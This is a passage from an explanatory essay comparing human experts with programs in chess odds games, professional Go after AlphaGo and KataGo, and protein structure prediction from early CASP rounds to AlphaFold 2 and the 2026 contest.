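Odds games measure the gap between humans and engines directly, because the two play each other. The most extensive experiments use Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess by playing itself. Its developers have made versions for games in which it starts without a knight, a rook or the queen. By December 2025 these bots had played over a million games on Lichess, a free chess site.

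The strictest test took place at a Jerusalem chess club in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games in which the engine started without a rook against players rated 2166 on average. The humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move and could win prize money. Leela played at blitz speed on home computers, one of which ran up to a dozen games at once. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, and that score of 22 out of 31 corresponds to a rating of 2321. Against opponents rated 2150 or higher, it won 9, drew 5 and lost 3, which corresponds to 2417.

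Twelve of the seventeen players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and improving young players are often better than their ratings, so the engine's true level may have been somewhat higher than those ratings indicate. The engine won both games at knight odds, one of them against the strongest player in the event, an international master. The organisers estimate that in slow chess the engine would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 when playing without a rook, and with a grandmaster rated about 2600 when playing without a knight.

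The engine does far better in fast games. Starting in February 2025, the rook-odds bot played 59 blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds per move. It won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. The grandmasters' average rating was 2714, so the bot's performance rating was 2909 without a rook. That is almost 600 points above its Jerusalem result, slightly more than the 500 that Leela's developers regard as the usual benefit of slow play. Thinking time is a large part of what limits a grandmaster.

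Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, has also played matches against the engine at odds. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the odds project, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura drew a one-minute match at queen odds but lost blitz matches 14–2 at knight odds and 9½–4½ at rook odds. Kaufman writes that Nakamura was surprised to lose the rook-odds match by so much. He had White in eight of its fourteen games.

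A player who starts a rook down loses against perfect play, but the engine wins anyway because its human opponents make mistakes. A game-theoretically perfect player never makes a move that worsens the result it can force, and in a lost position every move meets that standard. Suppose the engine must choose between two losing moves. After the first, any sensible play wins for the human, who goes wrong one time in twenty. After the second, the human must find the only winning move on ten turns in a row. If the human finds each one nine times out of ten, the chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. A perfect player could choose either move, but an engine that accounts for the opponent's likely errors chooses the second and avoids losing in 65 percent of games.

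Leela's developers built this preference into the engine with a setting called contempt, which makes it choose moves as if its opponent were weaker. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, credits contempt with making possible Leela's knight-odds match against the Czech grandmaster David Navara in March 2024. In the Jerusalem games, the engine kept the position complicated until the human overlooked something, often with little time left. It then wore down the human's remaining advantage as the human made smaller errors. The humans had little room for error, as shown by Lichess's accuracy scores, which measure as a percentage how close a player's moves come to an engine's. Nobody beat the engine at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 percent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent.

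Peter Gerdes, a reader of *Truth From Zero*, objected that a player seeking the highest possible Elo rating would not play perfectly in the game-theoretic sense, but would steer towards positions where the opponent was likely to err. Regan replied that his bound on the rating of perfect play already covered such players, because he assumed that a randomised Stockfish would score 10 to 15 percent against any strategy. This holds for the engine-based bound. The objection still applies to the older bound, which is based on a human who draws one game in fifty, because an opponent who constantly sets problems may well allow fewer draws than a perfect player who plays any drawing move.

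The rating that perfect play would earn does not limit the gap between machines and humans. If chess is a draw with best play, a perfect player could keep choosing quiet drawing moves and let a grandmaster draw many games. A slightly imperfect engine that exploited human weaknesses might win nearly every game and earn a higher rating against the same opponents. Its rating would depend largely on how often those opponents go wrong in difficult positions. Move quality cannot improve beyond zero error, but the Elo difference over fallible opponents grows without limit as their score approaches zero.

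Challenges held in 2026 suggest that Leela Chess Zero's results against humans are still improving. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which the engine gave up its queen for a knight, a deficit at which a grandmaster would normally resign. The first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games would win $300. At three minutes per player with no added time, the engine scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games. The organisers then added one second per move, and titled players played over 400 more games. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose international blitz rating was over 2700, finished ahead, by 20 points to 14, after losing on his first day. The next best player scored 25 to 32, and only two others reached about 30 percent.

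The bot had no neural network trained for these odds and used one trained for rook odds. It often played for closed positions in which the human had to give back material to make progress, and the humans needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it. The extra second per move helped them considerably, and Kaufman, who ran the contest, expects the bot's results to fall noticeably with each additional minute or second the human gets. He also expects the odds bots to improve faster than engines can in standard chess, where even a stronger engine draws most of its games against its nearest rivals.

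## Go

Strong programs changed professional Go within about two years, whereas strong engines changed elite chess very little. Go is therefore the best test so far of whether people can improve beyond a plateau once they have better examples to learn from.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. Black moves first, so White receives compensation points called komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5. To offset a difference in skill, the weaker player takes Black and places two or more stones before White's first move. Professionals hold ranks from 1-dan up to 9-dan.

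### Seventy years of professional moves

Shin and colleagues scored 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human. KataGo ran 10,000 simulations for each position, 58 billion in total, to find its own preferred move. It then estimated the probability of winning after that move and after the move the professional actually played. The researchers combined the two into a decision quality index:

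index = 100 − (win probability after KataGo's move − win probability after the human move)

Both probabilities are in percent. If KataGo's move leaves a 52 percent chance of winning and the professional's move leaves 49 percent, the index is 97.

The researchers then estimated how much each year raised or lowered the index, after adjusting for differences between players. These estimates show the plateau up to 2016 and the rise after it. The first ten moves were a small exception to the plateau, improving slightly in the 1980s and then getting worse again. The researchers suggest that players may have found better openings but dropped them because they could not tell how good the openings were.

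Professionals also began to play new sequences earlier in the game. For each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence absent from their records of earlier games, and subtracted its move number from 60. This novelty index should fall over time, since every new game adds to the known sequences. It did fall for decades, then jumped after strong Go programs arrived.

Before then, a novel move scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than a familiar one, after adjusting for the player and the move number. Afterwards, familiar moves scored 0.60 points higher than before and novel moves 1.11 points higher. Novel moves improved more, but by these figures they were still about 0.09 points worse on average than familiar ones. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* describes novel moves as contributing more than known ones after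 2017, which is true of the improvement but not of average quality.

### What the flat line can hide

The graph is easy to misread. In an essay on the study, Karlsson first wrote that the weakest professionals had become better than the strongest players before AI. He corrected this after the writer Gwern pointed out that the band around the line shows uncertainty about the average, not the spread of players. Similarly, the index cannot show whether the best player of 2020 was better than the best player of 2010, just as a precise estimate of people's average height cannot show how tall basketball players are.

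Because the yearly estimates are adjusted for differences between players, they depend on how players changed during their own careers. If each generation had entered the profession half a point better than the last and then stayed at that level, the adjustment would have absorbed the whole improvement and the line would still have been flat. The 66 flat years therefore show that professionals as a group did not improve during their careers, but they are weaker evidence that the professionals of 2015 were no better than those of 1965. The rise after 2016 does not have this weakness, because the same players got better.

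Scoring moves with an engine creates a different risk, because players who copy KataGo will get higher scores from KataGo even where another move was just as good. Shin and colleagues removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 percent of all the human moves, and the remaining moves showed a similar rise. (In the published paper, the 40 percent is the share of moves that matched, whereas Karlsson takes it to be the share of the improvement that players could have memorised.) They also found improvement in moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 nearly every game has reached a position that is new to both players, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations.

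These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they cannot rule out that professionals absorbed the program's general style and that KataGo scores that style highly. Results against programs would be better evidence because they do not depend on anyone's scoring of the moves.

### When players got the programs

DeepMind never released AlphaGo. For most of a year after it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, professionals could study its games but could not see what it would play in other positions. The first public program at least as strong as the best humans was an update to Leela in February 2017. Leela's successor, Leela Zero, followed later that year and became the basis of Leela Chess Zero.

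*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, compared the first 30 moves of 25,033 professional games from 2015 to 2019 with Leela Zero's choices. Before the February release, the average move gave up 2.47 percentage points of win probability. Afterwards the loss was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of 30.5 percent. Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement for familiar moves, though they used a different program as the judge.

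Each player makes 15 of the 30 opening moves, so a player who lost 2.47 points per move against an opponent who lost none would fall from an even chance of winning to about 13 percent by the end of the opening. With the smaller losses, the chance would be about 24 percent.

Other changes in professional Go could have coincided with the release, so Choi and colleagues compared countries. Interest in AlphaGo was far lower in Japan than in China or South Korea, and Chinese and South Korean professionals improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese ones. The true effect is probably larger, since Japanese players had access to the same programs. Players under 28 improved by 0.21 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Perhaps younger players learn faster, or older ones were more attached to the theory they grew up with.

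Karlsson reports that an earlier paper by Shin and two co-authors placed the turning point about 18 months after AlphaGo's match with Lee, around the release of Leela Zero. An amateur player commenting on his essay explains that access to the program mattered because a single surprising move teaches little, since a small change elsewhere on the board can make it wrong. A player with the program can try the obvious reply, see how the program responds, and learn why the move works. Go professionals apparently needed to test moves this way, whereas high jumpers could copy Fosbury just by watching him.

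### How much of the gap was convention

Professionals improved without access to strong programs during games. Of the four possible explanations of a plateau, this points to shared convention rather than a biological limit. Professionals learned standard corner sequences, called joseki, and played them against opponents who had learned the same ones. If both players made the same mistake, neither lost because of it. Lantz, in *go lives*, interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse, who thinks the programs' main lesson was that players could break off almost any pattern early when the rest of the board justified it, rather than the new patterns themselves.

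The 30.5 percent reduction is an average over almost three years in which professionals were still improving. After the release, the gap with Leela Zero shrank by about 0.12 points per quarter, compared with 0.007 before. If the improvement was steady, the average loss at the end of 2019 was about 1.1 points, and professionals had closed slightly more than half of the original gap.

A third to a half is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of the opening gap that came from convention. The share for whole games is probably smaller. Choi and colleagues found the largest improvement early in the game, where players rely most on standard sequences, and Shin and colleagues found a rise only up to move 50. A professional game can last well over 200 moves, and neither estimate covers the long fights that decide many games.

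DeepMind reported in 2017 that the neural network in AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, predicted professionals' moves only about half the time. In *A ceiling for human expertise*, Leech argues that since the program plays far better than any human, the best humans must choose an inferior move at least half the time. Leech reasons that human mastery of Go should be relatively complete because the game has few rules and gives fast, objective feedback, so experts in more complicated fields should make suboptimal decisions at least as often.

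The argument treats every disagreement as a mistake, but many Go positions offer several moves of about equal value, and even leading chess engines often disagree with each other. A disagreement rate also doesn't measure how much each disagreement loses, which could be a tenth of a percentage point or ten points. Leech also concedes that the moves of a game are not independent of each other.

The claim about feedback has a more basic weakness, which is that the result of a Go game seldom exposes a mistake that both players make. Professionals therefore had excellent feedback on how they compared with each other but poor feedback on how far they all were from perfect play. Other experts have the same problem unless they can check their work against something other than their colleagues' opinions, as engineers can when a bridge stands or falls.

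### What players expected before 2016

Professionals expressed their distance from perfect play in handicap stones, usually by asking how many a top player would need against God. Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods* reports that most 9-dan players in South Korea sincerely believed they could compete with God with a handicap.

Most of the surviving estimates of the gap between top professionals and perfect play are second-hand. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (BobMyers, 2005), a discussion on the Go site Sensei's Library, quotes Bruce Wilcox's book *EZ-GO*. According to Wilcox, most estimates put God three ranks above the top professionals, and one professional reportedly would not bet his life on a game against God without a four-stone handicap. The quotation names none of these players. A player whose life depended on winning would want far more than a 50 percent chance, so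 the four-stone answer is compatible with a belief that three stones, or even two, would make the game fair.

BobMyers tried to calculate how many stones separate professionals from God, meaning a perfect player. Commentators often find a winning move that the loser of a professional game missed. If this happens in half of all games, a player who always found such moves would win 75 percent of them, which he took to be worth about one and a half stones. He then guessed that God is three times as far above professionals as their own later analysis is, which gives four and a half stones. Another contributor objected that commentators usually find improvements, not clear wins, and that the other player could have improved earlier too.

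Expectations about machines were much less accurate. Choi and colleagues report that before AlphaGo, programs played at the level of human amateurs, and professionals did not believe a computer could ever beat them. On one rating scale, the older programs were below 2,000 and the best humans were around 3,800. Specialists thought a win over a top professional was at least a decade away. Lee expected to win all five games against AlphaGo, and other Go experts expected the same.

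The method that had forecast chess engines fairly well gave little reason for concern. A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn, so even with ideal pruning, searching one half-move deeper multiplies the work by about 16, compared with six in chess. A thousandfold increase in speed would add only two and a half half-moves of depth. AlphaGo avoided this problem by using neural networks to select a few promising moves and to estimate who was winning, so the trend in computing speed did not predict its strength. The experts did have one late warning, because AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in five private games a few months before the match with Lee.

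### AlphaGo's results

AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in March 2016. The fourth game was AlphaGo's only loss in 74 official games. Around the end of that year, an upgraded version won all 60 of its online games against professionals, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0.

AlphaGo Zero then won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee, according to Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*. A sweep gives only a minimum for the gap between the two programs. By the Elo formula, a program 600 points stronger would win all 100 games about one time in twenty, so the gap was very likely larger. DeepMind's own ratings put it at more than 1,400 points.

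The old estimates were in stones, so they cannot be compared with such a rating gap, only with the many handicap games that professionals have since played against programs.

### Handicap games up to 2026

The handicap stone is a slightly uneven unit. Nordic Go Dojo's *Values of handicap stone settings* uses the one-stone handicap as an example of the system's flaws. Black already moves first in an ordinary game, so a player who receives "one stone" gains only the komi. A two-stone handicap is worth only about one and a half extra moves, or roughly 18 points of territory.

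Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, regularly gives professionals a two-stone handicap in casual online games with one minute per move. Morse told Lantz that it wins about 90 percent of these games, and slightly fewer against the best players. Under the Elo formula, a 90 percent score corresponds to a lead of about 380 points, even after the handicap.

A more serious test took place in Seoul in July 2026. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world by a wide margin, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favor and a large prize at stake. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. People in the Go world had thought even one win would be a success for him, according to 观察者网's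 *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He lost the first game and won the other two.

| Date | Result for Shin Jin-seo | Moves | Points given up from a lead of 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Lost by resignation | 245 | More than 18.5 |
| 19 July | Won by 4.5 | 299 | 14 |
| 21 July | Won by 11.5 | 221 | 7 |

Live in the Future does a similar subtraction and concludes that the gap between human and program depends on style. Shin Jin-seo fought in the first game and avoided fights in the other two. The conclusion is plausible, but three games cannot establish it. Points are also a rough measure, because a player who is ahead will give up territory to make the win safer, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

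The restrictions on KataGo had the opposite effect. Its developers trained its handicap mode by having versions that ran many simulations play against versions that ran few. In this mode it chooses aggressive moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer badly, much like the contempt setting in the chess odds games. Morse says the organisers had turned some of these features down. He calculates that giving up only seven points would have made an even game without komi close, but says he does not believe it. Shin Jin-seo says that beating AI on even terms is currently impossible.

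His opening in the second game shows how much professionals have learned from programs. He chose a very long corner sequence that filled much of the board and left less room for complications. Human players still often go wrong in it, but he had memorised KataGo's answers.

Morse also thinks that Shin Jin-seo calculated variations better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging which of the resulting positions was best. This is one teacher's opinion, but if he is right, it would help explain why strong programs changed Go more than chess, because players can improve their judgement by studying examples more easily than they can learn to calculate further ahead.

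The two-stone games also clarify what the quality index measures. KataGo gave Shin Jin-seo a 99 percent chance of winning at the start of the third game, yet other professionals win only about one in ten games against Fine Art from the same start. KataGo's probabilities are for games between equally strong programs. A professional who gives up 2.47 points on a move has therefore made a mistake that a program would exploit but a human opponent often would not.

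### Comparing the stones

Shin Jin-seo, the world's best player in 2026, needed a handicap of about two stones for a competitive match against a restricted program in slow games. Other professionals need more than two stones in fast games, and probably about three against a program at full strength. The old estimates of three or four stones were for a perfect opponent, and KataGo is not perfect. *Champion Model Is No Go* describes a program that beat KataGo by tricking it into ending games too early, although that program was not strong at Go in the usual sense. KataGo's distance from perfect play is unknown, so two stones is only a minimum for the headroom above Shin.

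The players who made those estimates also had not studied with programs. Live in the Future puts Shin Jin-seo's rating 157 points above Lee's 2016 rating. If the scale has not drifted, Shin would win about 71 of 100 games against the Lee of 2016. The headroom above a top professional in 2005 was therefore probably larger than the 2026 match suggests, and quite possibly three stones or more.

Professionals' estimates of their distance from perfect play have held up rather well, but their expectations about machines were badly wrong. They could judge the distance partly from the mistakes they found when reviewing their own games, but those reviews gave them no information about how soon programmers would find a better method. The sponsors of the Seoul match plan to hold it every year and may remove some of the restrictions on KataGo, so the handicap that makes an even game should become clearer.

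## Protein structure prediction

Estimates of perfect play in chess and Go keep changing because nobody has a perfect player to measure against. Protein structure prediction has a firmer reference, because researchers can compare each prediction with a laboratory measurement whose accuracy is roughly known. For about ten years, the best groups' predictions for the hardest proteins were far less accurate than the measurements. By 2020, one program's predictions were almost as accurate.

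A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The task is to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. Laboratories measure shapes by scattering X-rays off crystals, by imaging frozen samples with electron microscopes (cryo-EM) or by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). All three methods are slow and expensive, whereas reading the order of the amino acids is cheap. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 results, write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that the problem had remained unsolved despite half a century of sustained effort.

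### CASP and its score

The standard test is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. According to *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*, John Moult of the University of Maryland and others founded it in 1994, and it has run every two years since. Laboratories that are about to publish a structure pass the amino acid sequence to the organisers, and research groups submit models of the shape. Independent assessors compare the models with the laboratory structure without knowing which group made each model. The organisers choose targets that are hard to predict, so a newly measured protein picked at random is usually easier, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* points out.

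The main score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. The assessor lays the model over the laboratory structure and measures how far each residue (one amino acid in the chain) lies from its measured position. The unit is the ångström (Å), a ten-billionth of a metre. Neighbouring residues in a chain are about 3.8 Å apart. The score is

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where Pₙ is the percentage of residues within n Å of their measured positions. Suppose a model has 100 residues, with 50 of them within 1 Å, 75 within 2 Å, 90 within 4 Å and 97 within 8 Å. It scores (50 + 75 + 90 + 97) / 4, or 78.

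According to the organisers' report on the 2018 contest, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), a random model scores between 20 and 30. A model that scores above about 50 usually has the right overall shape, and one that scores above about 75 has many atomic-level details right.

A residue 0.9 Å out of place gets full credit, and one 50 Å out lowers the score no more than one 9 Å out. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* describes a stricter version, GDT_HA, with cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If 20 residues in the example were within 0.5 Å, the same model would score 59 on GDT_HA.

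### Experts, servers and players

No unaided person ever held the record in protein structure prediction, because nobody can work out the positions of thousands of atoms in their head. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2018) describes two kinds of entrant. Servers run automatically and have three days to return a model. Expert groups may combine software with their own judgement and usually have up to three weeks. Specialists using software, like chess players consulting an engine, therefore set the plateau, rather than people working unaided.

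For much of CASP's history, methods with human input did better than servers. It is hard to say how much of the advantage came from judgement and how much from the extra time. Moult and colleagues mention a protein from 2016 for which one group's model scored 80 while 20 server models averaged 39, but comparing an outstanding model with an average exaggerates the difference between the categories. Human input had become rare by 2018. That year the second-best method on the hardest targets was itself a server, according to AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, an essay by a biologist who had entered the contest himself. (CASP numbers its rounds, so 2018 was CASP13 and 2020 was CASP14.)

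The nearest thing to a test of ordinary people's spatial judgement came from Foldit, an online game in which players reshape a protein while the software scores each shape. Susume (2018), in *Google-owned AI DeepMind wins CASP 13 protein folding competition*, recalls that players entered CASP in 2012 and 2014. One of the 2012 tasks was to improve a rough model supplied by the organisers. Foldit staff later found that the players had made shapes good enough to beat the other entrants' submissions, but the team had failed to identify them. This is weak evidence that the players were better than the specialists, because some of many attempts will be close to the true structure, and recognising them without the answer is a large part of the problem.

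### How flat the scores were

Predicting a protein's structure is easier when a laboratory has already measured a related protein that can serve as a template. By 2006, typical template-based models for targets of middling difficulty had about doubled in quality since the first contest, according to *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, the report on that year's round. The hardest targets, which CASP calls free modelling, have no recognisable relative. On these, predictors had gone from nearly random models to impressive ones for some small proteins, and then progress stopped.

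AlQuraishi describes the roughly ten years before the 2012 contest as "almost absolute stagnation". The journal version, *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019), calls the stagnation only "relative". Scores began to move in 2014 and rose clearly in 2016. Before then, models of hard targets longer than 100 residues had almost never scored above 50, the level at which the overall shape is right. In 2016, models of half of the 32 targets of that length did.

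The level of the plateau is less certain than its shape. In *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, a personal journal, automatic-ally (2018) reads AlQuraishi's chart as showing that the best group's average score on the hardest targets rose from about 40 in 2016 to about 58 in 2018. AlQuraishi says this gain was about 1.8 times the average gain of the previous two contests, which implies that scores had been rising by about 10 points per contest. The best group in 2012 would then have scored about 20, no better than a random model. The true 2012 score was probably somewhat higher, since predictors did get some small proteins right. One reader's estimates from a chart are also a shaky basis for this calculation.

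Comparisons between years are also imperfect because the definition of the hardest category may vary from one contest to the next, as Abriata and Dal Peraro warn in *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*. A group could improve and still get the same score if the proteins became harder. Even so, a decade of results close to random leaves little doubt that the field had stalled.

Protein structure prediction had stalled mainly for lack of data. When two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. In the aligned sequences of many related proteins, residues that change together are therefore probably close together in space, and enough of these contacts determine the overall shape. Researchers had worked out the method two decades earlier, AlQuraishi writes, but could test it only in simulation because they did not yet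 have large families of protein sequences. Genome sequencing later supplied these sequences.

Better statistics also improved contact prediction. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even if they are far apart. Newer models considered all pairs at once, so they could discount these indirect links. For many years, only about 20 percent of the most confident contact predictions were right. That figure rose from 27 percent in 2014 to 47 percent in 2016 and 70 percent in 2018, when deep neural networks took over.

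This plateau therefore had a different cause from the earlier ones. The protein specialists were waiting for measurements that other laboratories were making for other reasons, whereas Tinsley was close to the ceiling, chess players seem limited by memory and calculation, and Go professionals shared mistaken conventions.

### The ceiling set by experiment

Predicted protein structures are scored by how closely they match laboratory structures. Laboratory measurements contain errors, and two good measurements of the same protein differ a little, so a score of 100 is not a realistic target. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) put the expected limit at about 90 in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, their report on the 2020 contest. A model reaches 90 if, for example, 60 percent of its residues are within 1 Å of their measured positions and the rest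 are within 2 Å.

The figure comes from earlier contests. When scores were plotted against difficulty, the trend lines for the best models in those years reached about 90 at the easy end. The easiest proteins had close relatives of known structure, which left predictors little to get wrong, so the remaining disagreement was plausibly experimental error. Comparing two experiments gives a more direct estimate. In 2024 the organisers compared the water and ions around an RNA molecule in two independent cryo-EM studies to estimate the best agreement any prediction could achieve.

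The limit let researchers estimate how much programs could improve before any program reached it. If the best group averaged about 40 on the hardest targets in 2016, a perfect program could gain about 50 points, or 60 if the limit was too low. Chess had no such limit. Chance limits how well people can forecast world events, but nobody can measure that limit as directly. Researchers could not tell from the limit on protein prediction how long the improvement would take.

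### AlphaFold in 2018

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 with AlphaFold. Its neural network used the aligned sequences to estimate the probability of each possible distance between every pair of residues. The program turned these probabilities into a function that was lowest when the distances were most plausible, then adjusted the protein's shape step by step to reduce that function. DeepMind's team had started with the more elaborate folding procedures that were usual in the field, but found halfway through the contest that this simple adjustment was enough.

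AlphaFold placed first on the hardest targets, by an unusually wide margin for CASP. The best models of even the most difficult proteins now scored above 60. Other groups had improved too. AlQuraishi attributes about half of AlphaFold's gain to simple ideas and half to engineering. An academic group had independently come up with one of those ideas, predicting distances as well as contacts, and published it a few weeks before the results. He thinks the habit of predicting contacts and then passing them to a complicated folding program had become entrenched, so convention played some part in holding the field back.

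### What specialists expected next

In his 2018 essay, AlQuraishi suggested that if the trend continued, the average score on the hardest targets might reach about 85 in two more contests, by 2022. He added that there was "no real reason to believe" it would continue without new ideas, and that people had perhaps left the meeting too optimistic, since DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event. In the journal version, he allowed about five years to reach the same score.

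Privately, AlQuraishi was more cautious about the final gains in accuracy. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he recalls expecting a typical backbone error of 4 Å by 2022 and scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s. (The backbone is the main chain without its side groups.) He might even have said that an error of 1.6 Å was out of reach without simulating the physics of the molecule.

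The organisers had made a similar assumption when they set up a separate category for refining rough models in 2008. They expected that methods which learn from known proteins would stop improving before they placed the atoms correctly, and that physics-based methods would be needed after that. The 2020 results suggested that this was wrong.

### AlphaFold 2

In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 and a median backbone error of 1.6 Å. The next best group's median error was about 4 Å, roughly what AlQuraishi had expected the whole field to reach by 2022. On some proteins that group's model scored about 20, as bad as a random one, while AlphaFold 2's scored nearly 90. The organisers counted only four of 96 targets on which another group did better than AlphaFold 2, while AlQuraishi counts nine of 97.

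AlphaFold 2's lead is even clearer in the standardised scores that CASP uses for ranking. On each target, a group's score is how many standard deviations better than average its model is. AlphaFold 2 averaged 2.65 and the next group 1.00, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. Other groups had also improved, and the automatic servers of 2020 were about as good as the best entrants of any kind in 2018, including AlphaFold.

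Earlier programs reduced the aligned sequences to a table of how strongly each pair of residues changed together. AlphaFold 2 kept the sequences themselves and repeatedly reweighted them using its current estimate of the structure. DeepMind also trained all the model's stages together, using errors in the final structure to adjust each one.

The trend line for the best models ran from about 95 on the easiest targets to about 85 on the hardest, so models reached AlQuraishi's figure for 2022 in 2020. Even a forecast that repeated 2018's record jump of 18 points would have been too low, since it would have raised the score only from 58 to 76. AlQuraishi was about right on how far the score could go but wrong on the timing, by two years for the overall shapes and by most of a decade for the details. The ceiling on the score limited how wrong he could be about the size of the gap.

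About two thirds of the targets scored above 90, so the estimated ceiling of 90 was slightly too low. A model can also lose points for being right where the laboratory structure is wrong, just as chess players lost points for moves better than Rybka 3's. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes three targets from 2020 for which researchers had the original NMR data. On two of them, AlphaFold 2's model fitted the data at least as well as the laboratory structure did. On the third, a protein that moves a lot, it fitted worse.

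Crystals cause a related problem because the proteins packed into them press on each other, which can bend their surface loops. An assessor examined 105 residues, in seven targets, where the best models differed from the experiment, and found that 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule. At those points, the models probably show the protein's shape in a living cell better than the crystal does.

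Difficult targets also tended to have poorer measurements, so Kryshtafovych and colleagues could not tell whether the slightly lower scores on them came from errors in the program's predictions or in the laboratories' measurements. Some of the lowest scores were for proteins wrapped around their partners. One was a piece of a bacterial flagellum, the tail a bacterium swims with, in which each chain swaps a section with the next, but predictors had only the single chain to work with.

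### Since 2020

Prediction of single proteins has had little room left to improve. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found a small improvement in 2022 and almost none in 2024, although DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 in the meantime. The number of poor models was still falling. The best method in 2024 was a server that built its sequence alignments with special care. Protein size accounts for most of the remaining difficulty. Of the 21 targets on which the best model scored below 90, 18 came from proteins of at least 500 residues. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that groups missed no target's overall fold.

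Even general-purpose AI models can now do part of the original task. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) found that coding agents predicted protein structures reasonably well when they could search sequence and structure databases, and much worse when they couldn't. When the agents had made several predictions, they were barely better than chance at choosing the best one. On another benchmark, general models beat the best automatic methods of the early CASPs. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, argues that the models are remembering biological data from their training. The proteins from old contests are public, so only tests on new, unpublished structures can show whether Ouyang is right.

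The saturated task covers one chain and one shape. CASP has added others, and the 2024 results differ widely between them:

| Task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Almost unchanged since 2022, about as close as experimental error allows |
| Complexes of several proteins | About 0.8 out of 1 for contacts between the chains, with an unknown limit that is probably higher |
| Small molecules bound to proteins | AlphaFold 3's median error just over 1 Å, with many large misses |
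| RNA | Poor wherever no related structure existed |
| Molecules with several shapes | Accurate models of previously unseen shapes for one of ten targets |

Most of the differences again seem to come from data. No other category has as many known structures to learn from as single proteins do. The public archive released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024, and neural networks still predicted RNA no better than older methods did. Antibodies lack a different kind of data. The immune system makes them to fit a particular invader, so the two have no long shared history of matching mutations from which a program could infer which parts touch. Antibodies made up much of the hardest third of the protein complexes, and *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that each group got only about a quarter of those targets right.

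Headroom also depends on the accuracy that users need. Researchers who predict how drugs bind count an error below 2.5 Å as a success. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that this is accurate enough for a chemist choosing which compound to make next, and suggest 1 Å instead. About half of AlphaFold 3's predictions fail that stricter test. Groups were also poor at predicting how tightly the molecules bind, and they did no better when the organisers gave them the true structures, so perfect structure prediction would not solve that problem. Somebody estimating the headroom in 2010 would have needed to say whether the task was to predict the backbone of a single chain, which programs have since nearly solved, or everything a drug designer wants to know.

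CASP (2026) describes the 2024 results as suggesting "a performance plateau" for machine predictions. The organisers chose the 2026 categories to cover areas where deep learning still falls short, including antibodies and other immune complexes, molecules that take several shapes, RNA and DNA, bound molecules, and single proteins that are very large or have few known relatives.

The conference on the 2026 round opened in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article from China's Xinhua news agency, that a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects from the models they produce. The article gives ranks but no scores, and a team could come first whether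 accuracy across the field had improved greatly or not at all.

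## Long-standing records in mathematics

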